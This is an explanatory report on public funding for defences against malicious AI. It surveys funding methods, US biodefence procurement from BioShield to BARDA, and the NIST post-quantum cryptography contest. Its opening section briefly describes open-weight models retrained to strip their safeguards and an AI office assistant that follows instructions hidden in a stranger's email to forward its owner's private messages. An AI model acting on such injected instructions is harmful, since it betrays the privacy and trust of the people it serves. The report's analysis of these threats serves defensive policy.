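# Government funding for defences and remedies against malicious AI

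## What malicious AI is and why governments fund defences

Malicious AI is artificial intelligence that a person, group or state uses, builds or alters to do harm. The term covers a commercial product that a fraudster uses to clone a voice, as well as a system that an intelligence service has trained for sabotage. Predatory AI is malicious AI aimed at exploiting individuals, as in fraud, voice cloning and sexual extortion.

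Governments have begun to fund research into defences that prevent, detect or limit attacks using malicious AI, and into remedies that repair the harm afterwards, such as patching broken software, treating patients, removing an image or returning stolen money. Britain announced a package of such research in October 2026, and companies and foundations also fund related work.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, reports a steep rise in AI misuse, especially in cyberattacks and "nudification", the use of software to undress people in photographs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from November, draws on incident records up to the end of August and also places misuse and crime among the risks that are already most visible. Such records are a better guide to whether misuse is rising than to how common it is. According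 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February, most of what researchers know about fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement, and fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment.

### Three sources of harm

Attackers can obtain a harmful system in different ways, and who can stop them depends on the method.

The simplest way to attack with AI is to misuse a commercial model. The attacker is then a customer of the company that runs the model. The company sees the requests, can refuse them and can close the account, and it knows its product better than any ministry does. Public money probably adds least here, though it can pay for tests that the company did not design.

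When an adversary has built or altered an AI system, there is no company to block its misuse. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues objected that people had come to equate "AI safety" with checking private firms' products. They wanted the United States and its allies to prepare as well for hostile states whose models, or methods of making them, are nothing like those firms'.

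Altering a model takes far fewer resources than building one. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A user can retrain it on harmful examples until its safeguards are gone, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so a safeguard that works only on closed models gives defenders a year at best. The person running an altered model may also not know that anything is wrong with it. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) says that a model's provider, the sources of its training data and any outside document it reads while in use can all corrupt it.

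A model can also escape its operators' control without anyone intending harm. This is called loss of control, and it is not malicious AI. It is relevant here only where a public programme funds work on it alongside defences against attackers. Some programmes do this, and Zelikow and colleagues propose giving both jobs to the same government evaluators because both require close study of the most advanced models.

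Attacks are not always easy to distinguish from model misbehaviour. For example, an AI office assistant might read a stranger's email and follow instructions in it to forward its owner's private messages. The model misbehaved and its owner meant no harm, but this is an attack because the stranger intended harm. Rescorla also classifies such cases by whether someone supplied the input with malicious intent, and admits that some are blurry.

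He thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, because they can switch to open ones. He therefore advises governments to concentrate on what happens after models are misused. If he is right, funding only work to make models safer will not stop the most capable attackers.

### What a programme can pay for

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Controls on models act on the first two steps. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that act on the last three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the first harm or remedying the wider damage.

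For example, a criminal might use AI to write personal, convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will let him into the company's files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to spot such emails, and give very few of them access to sensitive documents. It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign state that buys the stolen files gets false information. This last measure is a remedy, because it reduces the harm from a theft that has already succeeded.

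For a research budget it helps to split the middle of this chain, because noticing an attack and containing it call for different work. That gives four stages:

- **Prevent.** Software screens orders for synthetic DNA and flags dangerous sequences before a supplier makes them.
- **Detect.** A monitoring network picks up an unfamiliar pathogen early in an outbreak.
- **Respond.** A computer network cuts off its infected parts automatically while backup systems keep essential services going.
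- **Repair.** Engineers rebuild the damaged systems from copies stored offline, without paying the ransom.

All four examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which groups them slightly differently. Its general term for them is societal resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from misuse that was not prevented.

Some repair is administrative, such as repaying fraud victims, which takes a fund and some rules. Other repair involves technical problems that research funding can help solve. A software patch has to close the hole without breaking other programs that rely on the same code, and it has to arrive before attackers get through. A laboratory has to develop a treatment for an altered pathogen. Removing an intimate image means finding copies that people have cropped, recoloured or renamed. For some victims there is also no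 substitute for repair, since an AI-generated image of child abuse does harm even when every viewer knows it is fake.

Even the administrative remedies need research to establish how well they work. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes and rapid repair plans among the remedies for an attack on critical infrastructure, but make no claim about their effectiveness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures are where AI is involved.

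### The public-good argument and its limits

The usual argument for government funding is that many defences are public goods. They benefit people who don't pay for them as well as those who do, so markets supply too little of them.

Suppose ten firms run the same free software, with a flaw that attackers can use. A fix costs £30 million and would gain each firm £8 million. Once somebody publishes it, all ten can install it. A firm that paid alone would lose £22 million, so no firm pays, even though the ten together would gain £80 million, or £50 million after the cost.

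If the ten firms split the cost equally, each would pay £3 million and come out £5 million ahead. Four firms could fund the defence alone, each paying £7.5 million for a gain of £8 million. But the other six would get the same £8 million for nothing, so every firm would rather wait for others to pay. Ten firms that know one another might still agree to share the cost through a trade association, but a hundred thousand small businesses and households almost certainly would not. A government can end the waiting by paying the £30 million out of taxes or by charging each beneficiary a share.

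Research also benefits people who didn't pay for it, and on a larger scale. The American Interest's *The BRAIN Initiative* (2013), an article in favour of public money for brain science, pointed out that people have gained far more from computers than the sales and profits of computer companies would suggest. These benefits also cross borders. A patch that Britain pays for protects firms in Germany, so each government has some reason to wait for another to pay first.

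It does not apply to everything labelled a defence, however. A bank that must refund defrauded customers has good reason to buy a fraud detector, and vendors will compete to sell it one. Google has built its own AI agent, Big Sleep, to look for unknown flaws in software. Where a buyer or builder already exists, a grant may just replace private money. The test is additionality, the extent to which public money produces work that would not have been done without it. In the example above, if four of the firms had been about to sign a deal, the government's £30 million would have bought nothing new.

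Governments also misjudge threats. The example's figures are given, but an official has to estimate them, partly from firms that have a motive to exaggerate because they want the state to pay. If the true gain were £2 million a firm, the ten firms would gain £20 million from a fix that cost £30 million, and they would have been right to refuse to pay for it. The shortage of statistics makes such errors more likely. The American Interest accepted the common worry about governments trying to pick winners, but answered that basic research, most of it non-profit, does not require them to choose among companies. That answer is weaker for defences, because someone eventually has to choose a product.

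Unlike ordinary public goods, defences against malicious AI can also help attackers. A tool that finds software flaws so that engineers can fix them will find the same flaws for an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between attack and defence as an open question and cites a biosecurity study, according to which attackers already have the advantage and AI may widen it. Publishing all of a programme's work could therefore do harm, although withholding all of it would give up much of the public benefit that justified the programme.

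### Five ways to pay

A government can fund defences in several ways. The choice depends mostly on how precisely it can describe what it wants in advance, and on who should lose the money if the attempt fails.

Grants suit problems for which nobody can yet define success. Researchers propose a project, other experts judge it, and the state pays whether or not the idea works. Researchers usually publish the results, which is appropriate for a public good. But nobody in particular is responsible for turning a finding into something that a hospital or a bank can use.

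A research agency programme has a fixed term, set goals and a programme manager who runs it. The model is DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which contributed to the creation of the internet. One of its current programmes, TRACTOR, aims to translate old software from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent a common class of memory errors. This method suits a problem with a clear goal and several possible routes to it, because the manager can fund rival teams and drop those that fall behind, but it relies heavily on the manager's judgement.

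In an open prize contest, the state pays for measured results. Contestants carry the cost of failure, and the organiser does not need to guess who is best. But the organiser must be able to measure the result. Judges can check whether a patch closes a hole and whether the program still runs afterwards, while a goal such as "making fraud harder" would be hard to judge. Contests also favour teams that can afford to lose, unless the organiser helps with their costs.

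An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated requirement. It suits products that counter a specific threat but would have no ordinary customers, such as a vaccine against a pathogen that no one has released. The state guarantees a buyer if the product meets the requirement, but the company still bears the risk that the science fails. Someone has to write the requirement years ahead, so the method is a poor fit for something like a detector of cloned voices, which new cloning software could defeat before delivery.

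State laboratories make sense when the work requires secrets or dangerous materials. Zelikow and colleagues expect that some countermeasures against AI will need classified data, police information or records from government systems, and they compare the work to vaccine research, where scientists have to handle the pathogen. Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests advanced models and also funds outside research. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. Such bodies give a government its own expertise, which helps it spend the rest of the budget sensibly, but they still depend on companies for access to the best models.

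A government can also give companies a reason to fund defences themselves. If the law makes a software maker liable for attacks through its product, the maker bears the loss and so has a reason to pay for the fix. Tax credits and public purchasing rules can also encourage companies to invest in defences. These measures cost the treasury less than funding research directly, but they do little about a threat that no existing company has the means to address.

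### The proposals of 2010 and 2018

*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) made an early case for public funding. McGinnis, a law professor who thought that people feared AI too much, argued that the United States could not stop other countries from developing AI and should instead support "friendly" AI, which would not decide on its own to harm humans. He was mainly concerned about loss of control, but he also argued that friendly systems could help find protection against dangerous ones if they kept a head start in computing power.

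He doubted that a prize would work, because the government had no clear definition of friendly AI or even of a useful step towards it. According to research he cited, prizes need a measurable goal and an impartial judge. He preferred the method used by the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and cheap and grow only after it had shown results. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* later repeated the call for grants, arguing that less free societies were more likely to produce malevolent AI.

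McGinnis contrasted his proposal with the view of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which he said "seems to suggest a hands-off approach by the government". He was right to hedge, because the section he cited, from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), is about regulation and does not discuss public grants. Yudkowsky expected Congress to adopt unworkable rules, and he distrusted review boards of eminent scientists because he thought the best researchers would understand the problem better than any committee. A few pages later he recommended "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one favours, but he did not say who should pay for it. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) had already criticised the same passage for neglecting the part that politics must play in making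 AI safe.

So Yudkowsky and McGinnis disagreed less than McGinnis's footnote implies. Part of Yudkowsky's objection also applies to grants, since a panel can misunderstand the science as easily as a regulator can. But a panel that funds a bad theory wastes its own budget, and other researchers remain free to ignore the theory, whereas a regulator would impose it on everyone.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford a year earlier, made deliberate harm a central concern. It excluded accidents and covered only people who use AI, or break into AI systems, to undermine someone else's security. It predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent and make new ones possible, whether against computer systems, through physical means such as drones, or in politics.

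They also asked who would pay for protection. Governments and large companies had the most to lose and could protect themselves, but small firms, poor states and private individuals would need defences that were built into ordinary products or very cheap. The authors thought that technology giants would supply many of these, as they had supplied spam filters, and would gain a still stronger hold on their customers by doing so. A defence against a single kind of attack was more likely to need outside funding from investors, philanthropists or governments. They suggested that a government or charity might pay rewards for flaws found in widely used AI software whose makers could not afford to, which is close to the case of the ten firms. Yet none of their four main recommendations was for a public research programme. They wanted policymakers and researchers to work together more closely, and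 mentioned money only in passing.

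## Biodefence after 2001

In September and October 2001, someone sent letters containing anthrax spores through the American post. The spores made 22 people ill, five of whom died. Anthrax is a bacterial infection that mainly affects grazing animals, and Americans rarely catch it naturally.

After the 2001 attacks, the government decided it needed more medical countermeasures, which are products such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests made against a specific threat. Few existed because companies had little commercial reason to develop them. According to *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report, drug companies said the diseases these products targeted were too rare to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a treatment.

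### A guaranteed buyer

The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 let the Department of Health and Human Services promise to buy a countermeasure that a company was still developing, up to eight years before the product was likely to get a licence. The contract fixed the quantity and the price. Congress had already set aside $5.6 billion for the first ten years. Developers said having the money in place helped them win over their managers and outside investors.

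The government paid only when it received a product that met the requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, pointed out in its report *Project Bioshield* (2007) that the Act reduced a company's market risk but not its development risk, the chance that the product never works.

The Act also let the health secretary authorise unlicensed products in an emergency if no adequate licensed alternative was available. The government could therefore stockpile vaccines and drugs that had not finished their trials.

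### How anthrax became an order for 75 million doses

A BioShield purchase starts at the Department of Homeland Security, which assesses whether a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent could do enough harm to affect national security. If so, the department formally determines that the agent is a "material threat". The health department cannot spend BioShield money without that determination, but the determination does not rank the threats or oblige anyone to buy anything. The list of material threats had 13 agents in 2007, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and plague, and 17 by 2026.

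A group of federal agencies then sets priorities, chaired by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that runs the programme. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes how Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies study what adversaries might do, while other specialists consider where a new pathogen could emerge. Officials combine this work with an estimate of each threat's potential to cause a public health emergency.

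Governments also need to know how many people to protect before they order a vaccine. Miller reported in *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract* that the aim was enough vaccine for 25 million Americans, or 75 million doses at three per person. But GAO found that the 75 million requirement was not based on objective data.

Officials also had to decide what kind of product they wanted. The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but it took six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds early research, wanted a vaccine that needed no more than three doses. In the late 1980s, Defence Department scientists had found a candidate based on a purified protein called recombinant protective antigen.

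NIAID hired two companies to develop the vaccine, VaxGen in California and Avecia in Britain, because vaccines often fail. It reimbursed their costs instead of fixing a price. The remaining steps were a purchase contract, which needed the president's approval, and delivery to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines.

### Why the VaxGen contract failed

In November 2004 the health department awarded VaxGen the first BioShield contract, worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of its vaccine. The first 25 million were due within two years. VaxGen never had more than 120 staff. When it won the contract, it was at least a year from completing its phase 2 trials, which test doses and safety in larger groups of people, and it had not finished testing whether the vaccine would keep in storage. Industry experts told GAO that the timetable was nearly impossible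 for any company.

The two sides also disagreed widely about the vaccine's chance of success. One health department official put it at 80 to 90 per cent, while VaxGen put it at 10 to 15 per cent. Industry experts would have given a vaccine at that stage about a 30 per cent chance, and expected it to need another five to eight years.

VaxGen estimated that the contract was worth an average of $88 million to $132 million before costs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, estimated that developing a vaccine cost $500 million or more. A large company with other work for its scientists had little reason to accept such terms. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* criticised BioShield for attracting small companies instead of the big drug makers it was meant to attract. Payment on delivery protected the taxpayer, but it did not keep out a bidder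 that expected to renegotiate. VaxGen's officials told GAO that they had counted on the government to be flexible about the deadlines.

The requirements then became stricter. The contract called for a vaccine suitable for "contingency use", a term the FDA does not use for such products. Seven months after the award, the FDA published draft guidance on emergency use, and VaxGen did not learn what data it would need until January 2006. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product would be about 30 per cent of the way to a licence, but the guidance seemed to require 85 to 90 per cent. The FDA had good reason to ask for more evidence, since the government might offer the vaccine to millions of healthy people, but VaxGen had not planned or budgeted for the extra tests.

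The government also bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap, which weakened the case for its order of VaxGen's new vaccine. The FDA told VaxGen that the new vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax ran out, and VaxGen concluded that it now had to meet a higher standard.

In May 2006 the health department extended the deadline by two years. That November the FDA stopped the next trial from starting because VaxGen had not shown that its vaccine was stable enough, and in December the department cancelled the contract. VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security improvements the department required. The purchase fund lost very little, but Miller expected a delay of at least three years, and by 2014 BioShield had still not obtained any doses of the recombinant vaccine.

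GAO recommended that in future the health department decide at the outset how it would use a product and set all the critical requirements. The department broadly agreed.

### BARDA and the stage before purchase

In the same month as the cancellation, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in response to wider problems with BioShield. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which NIAID is part, paid for early research, and BioShield paid for finished products. Companies had to find their own money for much of the work in between, which is expensive and often fails. This work included large trials, stability tests and the move from laboratory batches to mass production.

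BARDA pays companies to carry out specified parts of this work. The same law also let the government pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones. This made the contracts more attractive to companies with little capital but moved some of the development risk to the taxpayer. Under such a contract, VaxGen could have received up to $439 million before delivering anything, if it had met enough milestones.

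Congress also moved about $1.8 billion, nearly a third of the original BioShield fund, into advanced development. A promise to buy had not been enough to produce all the products the government wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011) reported that some of those involved still doubted whether the system had improved enough after these changes. A 2013 law allowed the government to sign purchase contracts up to ten years before delivery and required a five-year budget plan.

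### What the money bought

By 2014 the health department had committed $3.3 billion of BioShield money to purchases, as the Congressional Research Service set out:

| Threat | Main products | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 29 million doses of the existing vaccine and two antibody treatments | $1,454 million |
| Smallpox | 24 million doses of a vaccine for people who cannot take the standard one, and an antiviral drug | $1,085 million |
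| Botulinum toxin | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | $476 million |
| Radiation | Drugs that restore blood cells, remove radioactive particles or protect against radioactive iodine | $235 million |
| Nerve agents | A drug that stops seizures | $58 million |

About 90 per cent of the money went on three threats, and the programme had bought nothing against eight others on the list. That does not prove that officials chose badly, because a commercial drug may already work against a threat, or a product may be too far from completion to buy.

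More recent totals are larger but harder to interpret. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) credits BARDA with supporting 109 FDA approvals, licences and clearances by January 2026. These include diagnostic tests and new uses for existing products, so fewer than 109 are new medicines. BioShield had invested in 39 products, against a target of 43. The document gives the number delivered as 27 in one place and 34 in another.

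Doctors have used some of these products, mostly in natural outbreaks. ASPR lists two vaccines and six treatments used in recent responses, including the responses to mpox and Ebola. In 2024 a Louisiana patient with a form of anthrax that affects welders received antibodies from the stockpile and recovered well. The products therefore have some value even without an attack, but these cases do not measure how much safer the country is from an attack.

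The stockpile is also a permanent expense, because medicines expire. In 2007 GAO warned that BioThrax worth about $123 million would expire the following year. It proposed sharing the stock with the armed forces, which could use the older doses first. For drugs that have other buyers, the government can pay a supplier to hold a reserve and keep replacing it from normal stock, but this does not work for a product that only the government buys.

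### Threats that are not on the list

One objection to the BioShield method is that an attacker can choose a threat that is not on the list, or one can arise naturally. Even when a threat is listed, the vaccines and treatments may cover only part of it. Homeland Security had assessed Ebola as a threat by 2007. In July 2026, during an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of the virus, the FDA had licensed vaccines and treatments only for the Zaire species, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026).

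The usual response is to develop broad-spectrum products, which work against several agents, and production methods that companies can quickly adapt to a new one. In 2010, Congress was already considering how to encourage broad-spectrum products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2010). Such products may also sell outside biodefence. For example, BARDA supported an antibiotic for plague and tularemia that might also treat pneumonia and urinary infections.

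BARDA is running a prize contest for drugs that work across a family of viruses. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) reports that BARDA raised the total prize money from $100 million to $150 million in August and gave nine teams $2.5 million each. The teams are working on the virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya, which have no approved broad-spectrum antiviral.

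In the July plan, work on multiple threats and emerging diseases makes up about 65 per cent of the funding agencies estimate they need, not of the money Congress has provided. The list of threats still strongly influences what the government buys. ASPR says that BARDA's current funding does not allow it to buy products for emerging diseases in general, so its work on them has to fit under a listed threat, pandemic influenza or a technology with several uses.

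### Danger from the research itself

Another objection is that defensive research can put dangerous material in the wrong hands. The FBI closed its investigation of the anthrax letters in 2010, having concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, so if the FBI was right, the attack that led to the new biodefence programme came from within an existing one. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

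Supporters can reply that some of the work is impossible without the pathogen. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has one of the two laboratories in the world approved to hold live smallpox virus, and tests possible treatments there. Governments can limit the number of such laboratories, keep inventories and vet staff. These measures make theft by outsiders harder but offer less protection against a trusted scientist.

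Equipment can also be a risk. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'* covers a report that criticised federal sales of laboratory equipment. The same problem could arise with AI if researchers have to build or obtain harmful systems to test defences, so a budget for such work needs to include security from the start.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry instructions for the body to make a fragment of a virus, which provokes an immune response. Developers can change the instructions to target a different virus, which makes the technology useful against unexpected threats.

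The department said the vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and influenza, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). Scientists quoted in Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* called the official reasons factually incorrect. In May, the department had already revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

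BARDA's annual budget for advanced development rose from $950 million in 2023 to $1.05 billion in 2026. For 2027 the president requested $654 million, or $760 million if staff costs moved to another account are included, which is a cut of $290 million. The request would also reduce BioShield from $850 million to $725 million and end the separate $10 million for "Disease X", a name for an unknown future pathogen. But it would add about $325 million for pandemic preparedness, mainly to maintain a reserve of drug ingredients.

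The final budget can differ from the president's request, however. For 2026 the president asked for $2.8 billion for ASPR as a whole, and Congress provided $3.7 billion.

In the July plan, ASPR put the agencies' needs at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, which is $33.5 billion more than they would get if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. The agencies made these estimates without considering other demands on the budget. The plan also calculates the gap from the president's proposal for 2026 instead of the larger sums that Congress approved, but using the approved sums for BARDA and the stockpile would reduce the gap by only about $2 billion.

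Successful development adds to the pressure on the stockpile's budget. ASPR expects to have transferred up to 13 products from BioShield to that budget by 2029, and estimates that replenishing them will cost $2.8 billion over five years. It warns that products with no other buyers may disappear if the budget cannot cover them. The government would then lose both the protection and the money it had spent developing them.

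Responsibility for some of the work is also moving. Edwards (2026), in *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures*, reported that NIH had signed an agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Under their *Interagency Agreement*, NIH transfers money to the department, which awards contracts for countermeasures. BARDA's strategic plan expires in 2026, and GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, wants Congress to require a new one for 2027 to 2031.

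### A stable list and a testable product

This method works best when threats change slowly. In 2012 the health department was still buying an anthrax vaccine that had been available since 1970, so a contract signed ten years before delivery can make sense. Attackers who use AI can switch to a new model within months, so a list of dangerous models could be out of date before officials finish assessing it. A government could list harms instead, such as the use of cloned voices to deceive banks. BARDA already does something similar by funding treatments for burns or damaged blood cells, whatever the cause.

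The buyer also needs a way to tell whether a product works. Researchers cannot deliberately expose people to anthrax, so the FDA accepts evidence from animals. Even so, VaxGen and the government signed a contract without first agreeing on what evidence was needed. A detector of cloned voices would be even harder to specify, because new software could soon defeat it.

The biodefence method fits better where someone uses AI to help create a pathogen, a concern within the field of Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Laboratories could test a vaccine or drug against the pathogen even if it were new.

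## Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand attack by a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, opened an international contest for such methods in 2016. Nobody had a quantum computer large enough to break existing methods then, and nobody has one now. NIST published its requirements at the start, which the government had failed to do for VaxGen's vaccine, and anyone could test the entries.

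### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately. A bank, for example, publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. The two keys are mathematically related, so the system is safe only if nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the secret key.

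In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them quickly by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of that remainder are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one tries another.)

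RSA commonly uses 617-digit numbers. When successive powers of a smaller number are divided by one of these, the remainders eventually repeat in a pattern, and no published method lets an ordinary computer find the pattern's length in a reasonable time. A quantum computer could process a vast number of powers in one combined state, in which wrong answers tend to cancel out.

A variant of Shor's method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common public-key system. Cryptographers measure security in bits, where 128 bits means an attacker needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. In a table from CryptoExperts (2016), 2048-bit RSA has 112 bits of security against ordinary computers and 256-bit elliptic curves have 128, but both have none against a quantum computer. AES, a cipher for people who already share a secret key, still has 128 bits against a quantum computer when used with its longest key.

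Public-key cryptography has two main uses. It lets two computers agree on a secret key for a cipher such as AES, and it lets people sign things, so that a phone can check that an update really came from its maker. Key agreement is more urgent to protect, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists, whereas forging a signature requires having that computer at the time of the forgery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), which says that adversaries are already recording traffic to decrypt later.

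### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems holding long-term secrets need to change well before the machine arrives. He had already put the point as a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. There is a problem if

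*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's genetic records must stay secret for 20 years, replacing its encryption will take 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption will arrive in 15 years. An attacker who copies a record today can read it in year 15, five years too early. A record encrypted with the old system in year 8, just before the migration finishes, must stay secret until year 28, so an attacker who copies it can read it 13 years too early. This worst case equals the secrecy period (*x*) plus the migration time (*y*) minus the time until the quantum computer arrives (*z*).

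Faster migration would help, but even if the hospital migrated everything overnight, records that attackers had copied during the previous five years would still become readable too soon. Its payroll data might need to stay secret for only three years, and 3 + 8 is less than 15, so that part of the system could wait.

The rule's weak point is that nobody knows *z*. In April 2015 Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key system at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031, as quoted in Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* No such machine had appeared by 2026, as he thought more likely. The CryptoExperts slides define *z* more broadly, as the time until a large quantum computer is built or "any other relevant advance" occurs, and the second possibility turned out to matter in 2026.

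### The contest

NIST published its formal call for proposals in December 2016. Each entry needed a complete public specification and working code. NIST also defined five security levels by comparison with well-understood cryptographic methods. To meet the lowest level, a design had to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

The competition offered no prize money, unlike the later contests for software repair. The reward for winning was that much of the world would use the design. Universities, companies and research grants, including some from the European Union, funded the entrants.

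NIST had received 82 submissions by November 2017. It accepted 69 and put them all online, and researchers broke several within weeks. The entrants were well suited to finding flaws in each other's submissions because they understood the mathematics and gained from a rival's failure. They didn't need a quantum computer, because mathematicians can work out on paper what one could do.

NIST's own staff made the selections, after public comments and conferences, and explained them in published reports. They judged the designs mainly on security, but also considered speed and key size. They cut the field to 26 in January 2019, according to ISARA's *NIST Round Two*, and then to 15, according to Help Net Security's *NIST selects algorithms to form a post-quantum cryptography standard*. In July 2022 they chose four designs and kept another four for further study. NIST published the first three standards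 in August 2024.

| Design | Job | Mathematical basis | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on a key | Structured lattices | Standard, August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | Standard, August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | Standard, August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | Chosen July 2022 |
| HQC | Agreeing on a key | Error-correcting codes | Chosen March 2025 |

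A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is very hard in so many dimensions. Structured lattices have extra regularities that make the keys smaller and the calculations faster, but an attacker might exploit those regularities. NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because HQC depends on different mathematics. In 2022, NIST called for more signature designs, partly to rely less on structured lattices.

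NIST had a reason to hold its contest in public. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a secret weakness in a random number generator that NIST had standardised. NIST later withdrew the generator. The open contest did not satisfy everyone, and in 2022 Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on several entries, sued for records of NIST's dealings with the NSA.

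### How SIKE failed

SIKE, which had unusually small keys, was one of the four designs that NIST kept for further study in July 2022. Its security depended on how hard it was to find a secret map between two known elliptic curves. The basic idea dated from 2011.

Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered the secret key of the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. For the two sides to reach the same key, each had to publish extra information about its secret map. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to work out the map from that information. Larger keys did not solve the problem, and SIKE's designers accepted that the scheme was insecure.

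This was a success for the contest, whose purpose was to find bad designs. The break came before NIST had made SIKE a standard and before many people depended on it. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had tried SIKE on real connections, but alongside an older method, so an attacker would have had to break both. NIST also had other candidates, so it did not need to start again. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

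SIKE had survived five years of the contest and eleven years of study when two people broke it using 25-year-old mathematics. The winners could have a similar flaw. The contest lowered that risk by getting more people to look for flaws, but couldn't eliminate it, which is a good reason to pay for backups such as HQC.

### Migration costs more than invention

In July 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate left out national security systems, and the office warned that the figure was very uncertain. Agencies have to replace some old equipment because it cannot run the new methods.

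NIST published its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the plan's federal milestones as 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures. After 2035, NIST's standards will no longer allow the old public-key methods. NIST's contest took less than eight years from the formal call to the first standards, so on this timetable adoption will take longer than selection did.

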